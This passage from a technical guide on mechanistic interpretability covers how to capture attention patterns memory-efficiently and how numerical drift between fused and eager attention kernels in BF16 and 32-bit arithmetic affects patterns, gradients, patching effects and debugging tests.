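|---|---|---|
| Keep every pattern | 128 GiB | 16 GiB |
| Keep four layers | 16 GiB | 16 GiB |
| Compute only the 64 answer rows | 256 MiB | 128 MiB |
| Sum the weights within each passage | 512 KiB | 128 MiB |
| Process eight heads at a time | 512 KiB | 32 MiB |
| Move the sums to the CPU | 0 | 32 MiB |

From the third row on, the numbers assume 32-bit weights, which is what `sdpa_with_rows` returns.

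**Recording fewer layers** is usually the easiest way to save memory. Hooks on four attention modules keep only those layers' patterns, whereas `output_attentions=True` keeps every layer's. In TransformerLens, the `names_filter` argument of `run_with_cache` limits the cache in the same way. The temporary peak stays at 16 GiB, because each chosen layer still runs the whole eager function. If the job needs gradients, hooks alone don't help, because autograd saves tensors in every eager layer. The `mixed` function from earlier, which uses eager attention in four layers and a fused kernel in the rest, cuts what autograd saves for attention from 384 GiB to about 52 GiB.

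**Recomputing fewer query rows**, 64 instead of 8,192, reduces both columns of the table and saves time, because the fused kernel handles the rest of the computation. Slicing a full pattern doesn't free memory by itself, because `P[:, :, -64:]` is a view that keeps the whole 4 GiB tensor in memory. Calling `.clone()` on the slice makes a small copy and lets PyTorch free the original, but only after the layer has reached its 16 GiB peak.

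**Reduction before storage.** Most analyses end in an average, a sum or a maximum, and a hook can compute that on the GPU while the weights are still there. For the sums in the example:

```python
member = torch.zeros(n, 16, device=model.device)
for p, (start, end) in enumerate(passages):
    member[start:end, p] = 1

sums = {}
def keep_sums(module, args, output):
    sums[module.layer_idx] = output[1] @ member    # 1, 32, 64, 16

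for i in (10, 12, 14, 16):
    model.model.layers[i].self_attn.register_forward_hook(keep_sums)

with torch.no_grad():
    model(**inputs, rows=torch.arange(n - 64, n, device=model.device))
```

When `sdpa_with_rows` is the active backend, each row of 8,192 weights becomes 16 sums, and PyTorch frees the row once the layer is done.

Kang and colleagues keep even less data, one average per layer and head for each pair of a step and a region. In their example, that is 1,152 numbers per pair, however many tokens the step and region contain.

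A modified kernel can do the reduction without writing the weights to memory. The kernels from Volodichev and colleagues compute each row's entropy, largest weight and total weight on the prompt during the normal attention pass. Other statistics, such as the total weight each key token receives, require a second pass over the scores, because a row's weights are final only once its L is known. For one attention layer at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the single-pass statistics and a few looked-up weights added between 1 and 30%, depending on the head width and the length of the answer. Adding the totals per key raised this to between 16 and 87%.

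The relative overhead is smaller in a whole model, because attention is only part of the work. Computing all the statistics added 16% to the time of a forward pass of Qwen3-8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000, and took 22.5 KiB per answer token. The kernels don't support sliding windows or capped scores, and they don't yet work token by token during generation. FlashInspect's list of large weights is an alternative for monitoring during generation, and it added about 5% to the time per token in FlashInspect's own test.

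Projecting each head's output onto a single direction similarly reduces the per-head results from 2 GiB to 512 KiB per layer at 8,192 tokens.

A reduction can't be undone, so a researcher who later wants to know which word in a passage received the attention has to run the model again. For exploratory work on a short prompt, keeping the full rows is often better.

Processing eight heads at a time cuts the temporary memory to a quarter, but the stored result stays the same size. In the example, this saves less than 100 MiB, which is hardly worth the extra code. It helps more when one layer's temporary tensors don't fit on the GPU and the analysis needs every row, for example to compute the total weight each key receives.

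Computing the dense weights in small groups of heads is slow. On the short inputs above, it took 35.9 milliseconds per layer one head at a time, compared with 1.19 milliseconds for all heads together. Volodichev and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the loop itself. The largest group that fits in memory is therefore the best choice. For Llama-3.1-8B, the group size should be a multiple of four, so that query heads that share a key head stay together.

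**Moving tensors to the CPU** comes last because it doesn't reduce the amount of data. Copying all 128 GiB of patterns would take over five seconds at 25 GB per second, a realistic rate for the connection between an A100 and its host, and the host would need 128 GiB of free memory. The GPU would still need the temporary space for each layer. Moving patterns to the CPU is reasonable when an analysis needs them in full and 4 GiB per layer is too much to accumulate on the GPU.

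Small copies can also be slow, because reading a value from the GPU normally makes Python wait until the GPU has finished its queued work. The code from Volodichev and colleagues reads ten small values per layer. On inputs of at most 253 tokens, collecting their statistics increased the time for a forward pass from 33 to 108 milliseconds, although the GPU's own work rose only from 13 to 18 milliseconds. The reads, the Python code and many small GPU operations all contributed to the slowdown. A hook that calls `.item()` or `.cpu()` in every layer has the same problem, so it's better to leave small results on the GPU and copy them all after the pass.

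## Numerical differences between fused and eager attention

Two correct implementations of attention rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even with the same weights and prompt. The differences, called numerical drift, are usually small. But a researcher who uses a pattern read under eager attention to describe a model that normally runs a fused kernel needs to know how large the drift is and how to tell it from a bug.

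### Why equal formulas give different numbers

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the hardware rounds after almost every operation, and the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. BF16 keeps 8 significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s first and then adding their sum to 256 gives 258.

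More precise formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds up four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders, using 64-bit arithmetic. The correct total is 0, but the random orders produce 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of 0.

A fused kernel sums each row tile by tile and rescales its running totals along the way, so it performs operations in a different order from eager attention. This causes most of the numerical difference in a 32-bit model, but in a 16-bit model the larger cause is that the two methods round at different points.

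### Where each path rounds

When a GPU multiplies two BF16 matrices, it normally adds up the products in 32 bits and rounds the result to BF16 when writing it to memory. Eager attention writes a tensor after every step, so it rounds each time, whereas a fused kernel keeps most of its intermediate values in 32 bits.

| Step | Eager attention | Fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of query and key | Rounds to BF16 | Stays in 32 bits |
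| Multiplication by the scale | Rounds to BF16 again | Stays in 32 bits |
| Exponentials and their sum | 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Weights that multiply the values | Rounds after dividing by the sum | Rounds before dividing by the sum |
| Sum of weighted values | 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Head output z | Rounds to BF16 | Rounds to BF16 |

The code is consistent with this table. The eager function shown earlier rounds the scores twice before the softmax converts them to 32 bits. In TransformerLens, the code for models like GPT-2 also computes and scales the scores in the tensors' own format unless the model is set to use 32-bit scores.

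*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists FlashAttention-3 as using BF16 inputs for each matrix multiplication and 32-bit running totals and row statistics. A copy of the kernel's code on Hugging Face stores the sum of exponentials in 32 bits and divides by it at the end. Independent kernels can follow the same scheme. For example, one in the ejkernel library converts the exponentials to BF16 just before multiplying them by the values.

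Unfused implementations don't all round at the same points either. A debugging script on Hugging Face, written to compare PyTorch's math backend with eager code, multiplies the queries and keys each by the square root of the scale before taking their product. Recent PyTorch releases also keep the math backend's intermediate values in 32 bits when the inputs are BF16, so an unfused implementation may not round as shown in the left column.

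### A score near 20

BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a score near 20 can move it by up to 0.0625, which changes its exponential by about 6%. With heads 128 wide, a score of 20 comes from a dot product of about 226, where BF16 numbers are 1 apart, so the earlier rounding of the dot product can move the score by another 0.044. Together the two roundings can change an unnormalised weight by 11%.

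Suppose a query has only two keys, A and B, with dot products 226.6 and 226.4. The scores should be 20.029 and 20.011. Eager attention rounds the dot products to 227 and 226, scales them to 20.064 and 19.976, and rounds those to 20.125 and 20, which widens the gap between the scores from 0.018 to 0.125.

The fused kernel keeps the scores in 32 bits. It computes exponentials of 1 for A and 0.98248 for B, adds them to get 1.98248, and then rounds B's exponential to 0.98438 before multiplying by the values.

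| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5044 | 0.4956 | 1 |
| Eager attention | 0.5313 | 0.4688 | 1 |
| Fused kernel, in effect | 0.5044 | 0.4965 | 1.001 |

If the two values are 10 and 20, the exact head output is 14.96. Before output rounding, eager attention gives 14.69 and the fused kernel gives 14.97.

The eager row's weights are off by more than 5%, even though it is the row that sums to 1, while the largest error in the fused kernel's row is 0.2%. So the pattern read from eager attention can be less accurate than the one the fused kernel used. It is still an accurate record of what the eager run computed, including the errors.

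How much this matters depends on the size of the scores:

| Size of the score | Distance between BF16 numbers | Largest change in the exponential from one rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.4% |
| 4 to 8 | 0.031 | 1.6% |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 6.4% |
| 64 to 128 | 0.5 | 28% |

The exact attention pattern depends only on the differences between scores, but the rounding error depends on the scores' absolute size. If one head's scores lie between 0 and 2 and another head has the same scores plus 60, their patterns should be identical, but eager attention in BF16 rounds the second head's scores to multiples of 0.25. FP16 has three more significant bits than BF16, so its rounding errors here are an eighth as large.

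It is therefore better to approximate the fused kernel's pattern by capturing the rotated queries and keys from the fused run and recomputing the weights in 32 bits, as `sdpa_with_rows` does. The remaining difference comes mainly from the kernel's rounding of its exponentials, which changes each weight by at most 0.4%.

At ordinary scores, recovering weights as exp(S − L) works as well as using a separately saved row maximum and normaliser. At scores near 50,000, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.004 apart, so L is rounded too much to recover the weights accurately. Chen and colleagues' 32-bit baseline kernel therefore saves the row maximum and normaliser separately.

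### Measurements of the forward pass

The TransformerLens figure mentioned earlier, a drift of about 0.001 between eager attention and SDPA in 32-bit arithmetic, is the closest to most users' situation. The documentation attributes the drift to kernels doing operations in a different order. It doesn't specify the model, the prompt or the quantity compared, so the figure is only a rough guide. The figure also doesn't apply to BF16, where the rounding steps are 65,536 times as coarse.

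An older study, *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (Golden, Hsia and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the example above. It compared FlashAttention and standard attention, both in BF16, with standard attention in 64 bits, using random queries, keys and values. FlashAttention's largest output error was about ten times that of standard attention in BF16. The gap between the two methods grew with sequence length and shrank with larger tiles, which fits the paper's explanation that each rescaling adds a rounding error.

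That result may not apply directly to current kernels, for two reasons. First, Golden and colleagues measured their own reimplementation because they needed to vary the number format inside the algorithm, which the real kernel doesn't allow. They checked the reimplementation against the original kernel, but if it stores running totals in BF16, every rescaling rounds them coarsely, whereas a kernel with 32-bit totals loses almost no precision. Second, the random vectors they used tend to give small scores, for which eager attention's extra rounding does little harm. The comparison by Shah and colleagues described earlier gave the opposite ranking. It used real kernels, so it is better evidence about what people run now, though neither comparison used activations from a trained language model.

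Golden and colleagues also trained a text-to-image model with each method. The two models' weights diverged, but 2 to 5 times less than those of models trained in FP16 and FP32, and no faster than those of models trained from different random initialisations. This suggests the forward error is tolerable for training, although the study measured only the distance between weights, not the quality of the trained models.

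### Batch size changes the numbers too

Even with one backend, a prompt's activations can depend on how many other prompts share the batch. Matrix multiplication libraries divide the work differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab shows this by multiplying a single row by a matrix, then multiplying 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The results for the shared row should be identical, but in 32-bit floating point they differ by up to 1,669. The difference is so large because the example uses values up to 1,000 whose products nearly cancel, but the effect also occurs with ordinary activations.

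These numerical differences can change the generated text. The same work sampled 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, always taking the most likely token. The completions should have been identical, but there were 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

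The forward pass of a language model normally gives bit-for-bit the same result if the whole batch is the same, which rules out the popular explanation that GPUs are unpredictable. The load on the server varied, and with it the batch size. In this early implementation, fixing the order increased the time for a test of 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B from 26 seconds to 42.

During generation, each head has only one query per pass, so a kernel may split the keys among several processors and combine their partial results. It normally doesn't do this when processing a whole prompt. Rerunning a finished text therefore doesn't always reproduce the activations from generation bit for bit.

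A reinforcement learning run in which one program generated text and another computed the same model's probabilities for training gives some idea of the size of such differences. With a standard correction for the mismatch, the KL divergence between the two, which measures how far apart their probabilities were, stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a probability of 52% instead of 50%.

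### Gradients can be much less accurate than outputs

Gradients can have large errors even when errors in the forward pass are small. Two studies traced failed training runs to the backward pass of fused attention.

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) reproduces a known failure in which a GPT-2 model's loss explodes after several thousand training steps with FlashAttention in BF16. Processing the whole sequence as one tile didn't prevent the failure, so tiling wasn't the cause. Using FlashAttention in the second layer alone was enough to trigger it.

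They traced the failure to D, a term in the softmax gradient that a fused kernel computes from the head output z and its gradient g. This shortcut is exact only if z is exact, but z has been rounded to BF16. Computing z in 32 bits kept training stable, as did computing D from the attention weights P and their gradient dP. PyTorch uses the second method to differentiate an ordinary softmax, which probably explains why standard attention didn't fail.

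The rounding errors were also biased. When several keys tie for the highest score, their exponentials are all exactly 1, so the kernel adds their values unchanged. If those values are mostly negative, the sums tend to round in the same direction. In one addition from the paper, −4.704 becomes −4.719. The bias in z then pushed the weights in the same direction at every step. Because rounding error can be biased, averaging over more prompts may not remove it.

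Chen and colleagues found a second problem that exact head outputs would not solve. They trained a model with 450 million parameters using FlashAttention-3. After 25 billion tokens, the gradients began to grow and reached a thousand times their earlier size, without any overflow. Recomputing only the backward pass of attention in 32 bits, in two layers, cut the size of the model's gradient by more than a factor of 100. (The same study tried the fix that Qiu and Yao released, but training stalled early on.)

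The second problem comes from rounding dS, the gradient of the scores. Every row of dS should sum to 0, so adding the same vector to all the keys shouldn't change the gradient of the query. FlashAttention-3 rounds dS to BF16 before multiplying it by the keys, so the rounded rows may no longer sum to 0. Suppose a row of dS is 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0. Rounding to BF16 changes the first entry to 1, so the row sums to about −0.0029. If all four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate and the scale is 1/8, the first coordinate of the query gradient is about −24 instead of 0.

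On eight inputs captured from the two faulty layers, the median errors relative to a 64-bit calculation were:

| Method | Query gradient | Key gradient | Value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 85.6% | 0.37% |
| The same, with a more accurate forward softmax | 219% | 13.3% | 0.33% |
| Attention computed in 32 bits | 0.38% | 0.37% | 0.17% |

Scores in these layers were extreme, typically in the thousands or tens of thousands, and most queries put nearly all their weight on one key. In one of the layers, in a healthy version of the model, FlashAttention-3's query gradient had an error of about 12%, as did the cuDNN kernel's. On a set of mostly synthetic inputs, the median error was 0.26%. The study covers one small model with a head dimension of 64, so these figures may not apply to Llama-3.1-8B.

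The table suggests that attribution with frozen attention patterns is much safer than attribution through the scores. Freezing the patterns sends gradients only through the values, and the median error in the value gradients stayed below 1% even in the faulty layers. Explaining why a head attended where it did requires the query and key gradients, which are more prone to error.

Eager attention in BF16 avoids the shortcut for D, but it also rounds dS to BF16 before multiplying it by the keys. Loading the model in 32 bits is more reliable, and the model can still use a fused kernel because SDPA's memory-efficient backend accepts 32-bit inputs. FlashAttention's backward pass may also add its partial results in a varying order, so identical runs can return slightly different gradients.

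### Rounding each head's contribution separately

Splitting the output projection by head is mathematically exact but adds rounding steps. The model sums all 4,096 products for each output number in 32 bits and rounds once. A BF16 implementation of the split rounds each of the 32 per-head results before adding them.

Rounding each head's contribution to BF16 before summing causes the largest relative errors when the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two heads contribute 5.03 and −4.98 to the same coordinate. The full projection computes their sum, 0.05, and stores it almost exactly. If code rounds each contribution first, they become 5.03125 and −4.96875, and their sum is 0.0625, which is 25% too large.

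With 32 heads whose results are between 1 and 2 in magnitude, rounding can shift the sum by up to 0.125. If the errors are independent, a shift of about 0.013 is more typical. That is negligible for a sum of 20 but not for one of 0.05.

The code in the section on the output projection avoids this by converting z and W_O to 32 bits before splitting them by head. It runs after the layer, so it doesn't change the model's computation. The sum of its per-head outputs is usually closer to the exact answer than the layer's stored output is.

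The `use_attn_result` option is different because it replaces the single projection inside the forward pass. In a BF16 model, turning it on can therefore change the predictions slightly, even if no hook edits anything. This change is unimportant at the bridge's 32-bit default, but a user who loads the model in BF16 to save memory should keep the option either on or off throughout an experiment.

### When drift matters

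Text generation magnifies drift because a single different token changes everything after it. A BF16 model usually produces BF16 logits, in which two tokens with logits of 20.05 and 20.01 both round to 20, so the stored values no longer show which was higher. Different text from two backends is therefore weak evidence of a bug. Feeding both backends the same finished text and comparing their logits at each position is more informative.

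**Small patching effects** suffer from the same coarse logits. Near 20, the difference between two stored logits can only change in steps of 0.125, so an effect of 0.05 may disappear or look more than twice as large. One can avoid this last rounding by computing the difference from the final hidden state in 32 bits:

```python
final = {}
handle = model.lm_head.register_forward_pre_hook(
    lambda module, args: final.update(h=args[0]))
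model(**inputs)
handle.remove()

U = model.lm_head.weight
diff = final["h"][0, -1].float() @ (U[token_a].float() - U[token_b].float())
```

The hidden state still contains numerical drift from earlier layers. A change in batch size can cause some of this drift, which is easy to overlook because researchers often run the original prompt alone and then the patched versions in a large batch. Including an unpatched copy of the prompt in that batch gives a better baseline. Most matrix multiplication libraries compute every position in a batch the same way, although Thinking Machines Lab describes one strategy that doesn't.

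A simple control is to patch a prompt's own activations back into the model's run on that prompt. With the same backend and batch, the output should be bitwise identical to the unpatched output. If it isn't, patching effects smaller than the difference mean little.

Backend differences can also matter when using a dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, that was trained on activations from another backend. Drift of a percent or less is probably smaller than the dictionary's reconstruction error, but it can still change which features are active. A feature whose input is just above its threshold under one backend can be just below it under another. Strongly active features should stay active, but a claim that a weak feature is on or off needs checking on both backends.

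These numerical differences matter little when both arms of a comparison use the same backend, number format and batch shape. The rounding errors don't cancel exactly, because they depend on the activations, but they don't systematically favor either arm. A large effect measured this way needs no correction for drift. The comparison alone can't establish that a small effect also exists when someone else runs the model with different settings.

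### Telling drift from a bug

The tests below start with quick checks on one layer and end with complete runs. Each assumes that the earlier ones passed, so it's best to stop at the first failure. The tolerances are for BF16 and are rules of thumb, apart from the first two.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each row of the pattern sums to 1 | Within 0.004 | Scores read instead of weights, or a wrong L |
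| 2. Masked entries are 0 | Exactly | A missing or inverted mask |
| 3. P times V reproduces z | Error below 1% of P times the absolute values of V | A missing rotation or cap, or the wrong key head |
| 4. Per-head results plus bias reproduce the layer's output | Error below 1% of the sum of the terms' absolute values | A wrong slice, a missing adapter, or a bias counted twice |
| 5. The gap between backends shrinks in 32 bits | By a factor of hundreds or more | Two different formulas |
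| 6. The effect exceeds the gap between backends | By several times | An effect too small to trust |

The first test should sum each row of attention weights in 32 bits. Rounding a weight to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%, so the sum of a row of rounded weights can differ from 1 by at most 0.004. The largest deviation Chen and colleagues found in 295,008 such rows was 0.0034. Rows recomputed in 32 bits should sum to within about 0.00001 of 1. In models with a learned sink, rows should instead sum to less than 1.

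The second test allows no tolerance because rounding can't give a masked key any weight. It should check padding keys as well as later tokens, but skip rows where the query is a padding token, since those rows have no correct values.

Tests 3 and 4 compare the error with a sum of absolute values because heads and tokens can cancel. An output close to 0 may have a large relative error for innocent reasons. For test 3, this function recomputes attention for one unpadded prompt in 64 bits:

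```python
def check_z(q, k, v, z, scale):
    # all four: heads × n × width, with shared k and v heads repeated
    q, k, v, z = (t.double() for t in (q, k, v, z))
    S = scale * (q @ k.transpose(-1, -2))
    future = torch.ones_like(S[0], dtype=torch.bool).triu(1)
    P = S.masked_fill(future, float("-inf")).softmax(-1)
    error = (P @ v - z).abs()
    allowed = 0.01 * (P @ v.abs())
    return (error / allowed).max()    # should be below 1
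```

The inputs should come from a single run with a fused kernel. If z comes from an eager run, the rounding described above can push the result above 1 when scores are large, even though nothing is wrong. The test for an eager run is to multiply the pattern it returned by the values instead. Combining a pattern from one backend with head outputs from the other isn't a fair test of either.

The fifth test compares whole models:

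```python
def logits(backend):
    model.set_attn_implementation(backend)
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(**inputs).logits.float()

gap_16 = (logits("eager") - logits("sdpa")).abs().max()
model.float()
gap_32 = (logits("eager") - logits("sdpa")).abs().max()
```

Converting BF16 weights to 32 bits doesn't change their values, so only the precision of the arithmetic differs. If the gap is 0.3 in BF16 and 0.001 in 32 bits, it is rounding drift. If it stays near 0.3, the backends are computing different things, as they did in the Llama masking bug. PyTorch's TF32 mode has to be off for this test, because it multiplies 32-bit matrices with only about the precision of FP16 and can keep the gap from shrinking.

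The fused kernels don't support 64-bit inputs, so in a 64-bit run SDPA switches to its math backend and the test no longer involves a fused kernel. The eager function also converts the scores to 32 bits for the softmax, whatever format the model uses, which limits how far the gap can fall. Checking one layer in 64 bits is therefore more useful than running the whole model in 64 bits. The function above can do this with inputs from a 32-bit run and a tolerance much tighter than 1%.

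When the fifth test fails, comparing the hidden states after each layer usually shows where to look. Drift tends to build up gradually, while a bug often produces a jump at the first layer it affects.

The last test requires running the model with and without the intervention on both backends. Suppose patching a head lowers a logit difference from 2.31 to 1.90 with eager attention, and from 2.25 to 1.86 with SDPA. The unpatched runs differ by 0.06, but the effects are 0.41 and 0.39, so the backend changes the effect by only 0.02, which is too little to threaten the finding. With the same disagreement, an effect of 0.03 would not be reliable, at least on one prompt. Running more prompts would help if the disagreement changes sign from prompt to prompt, but not if it always has the same sign.
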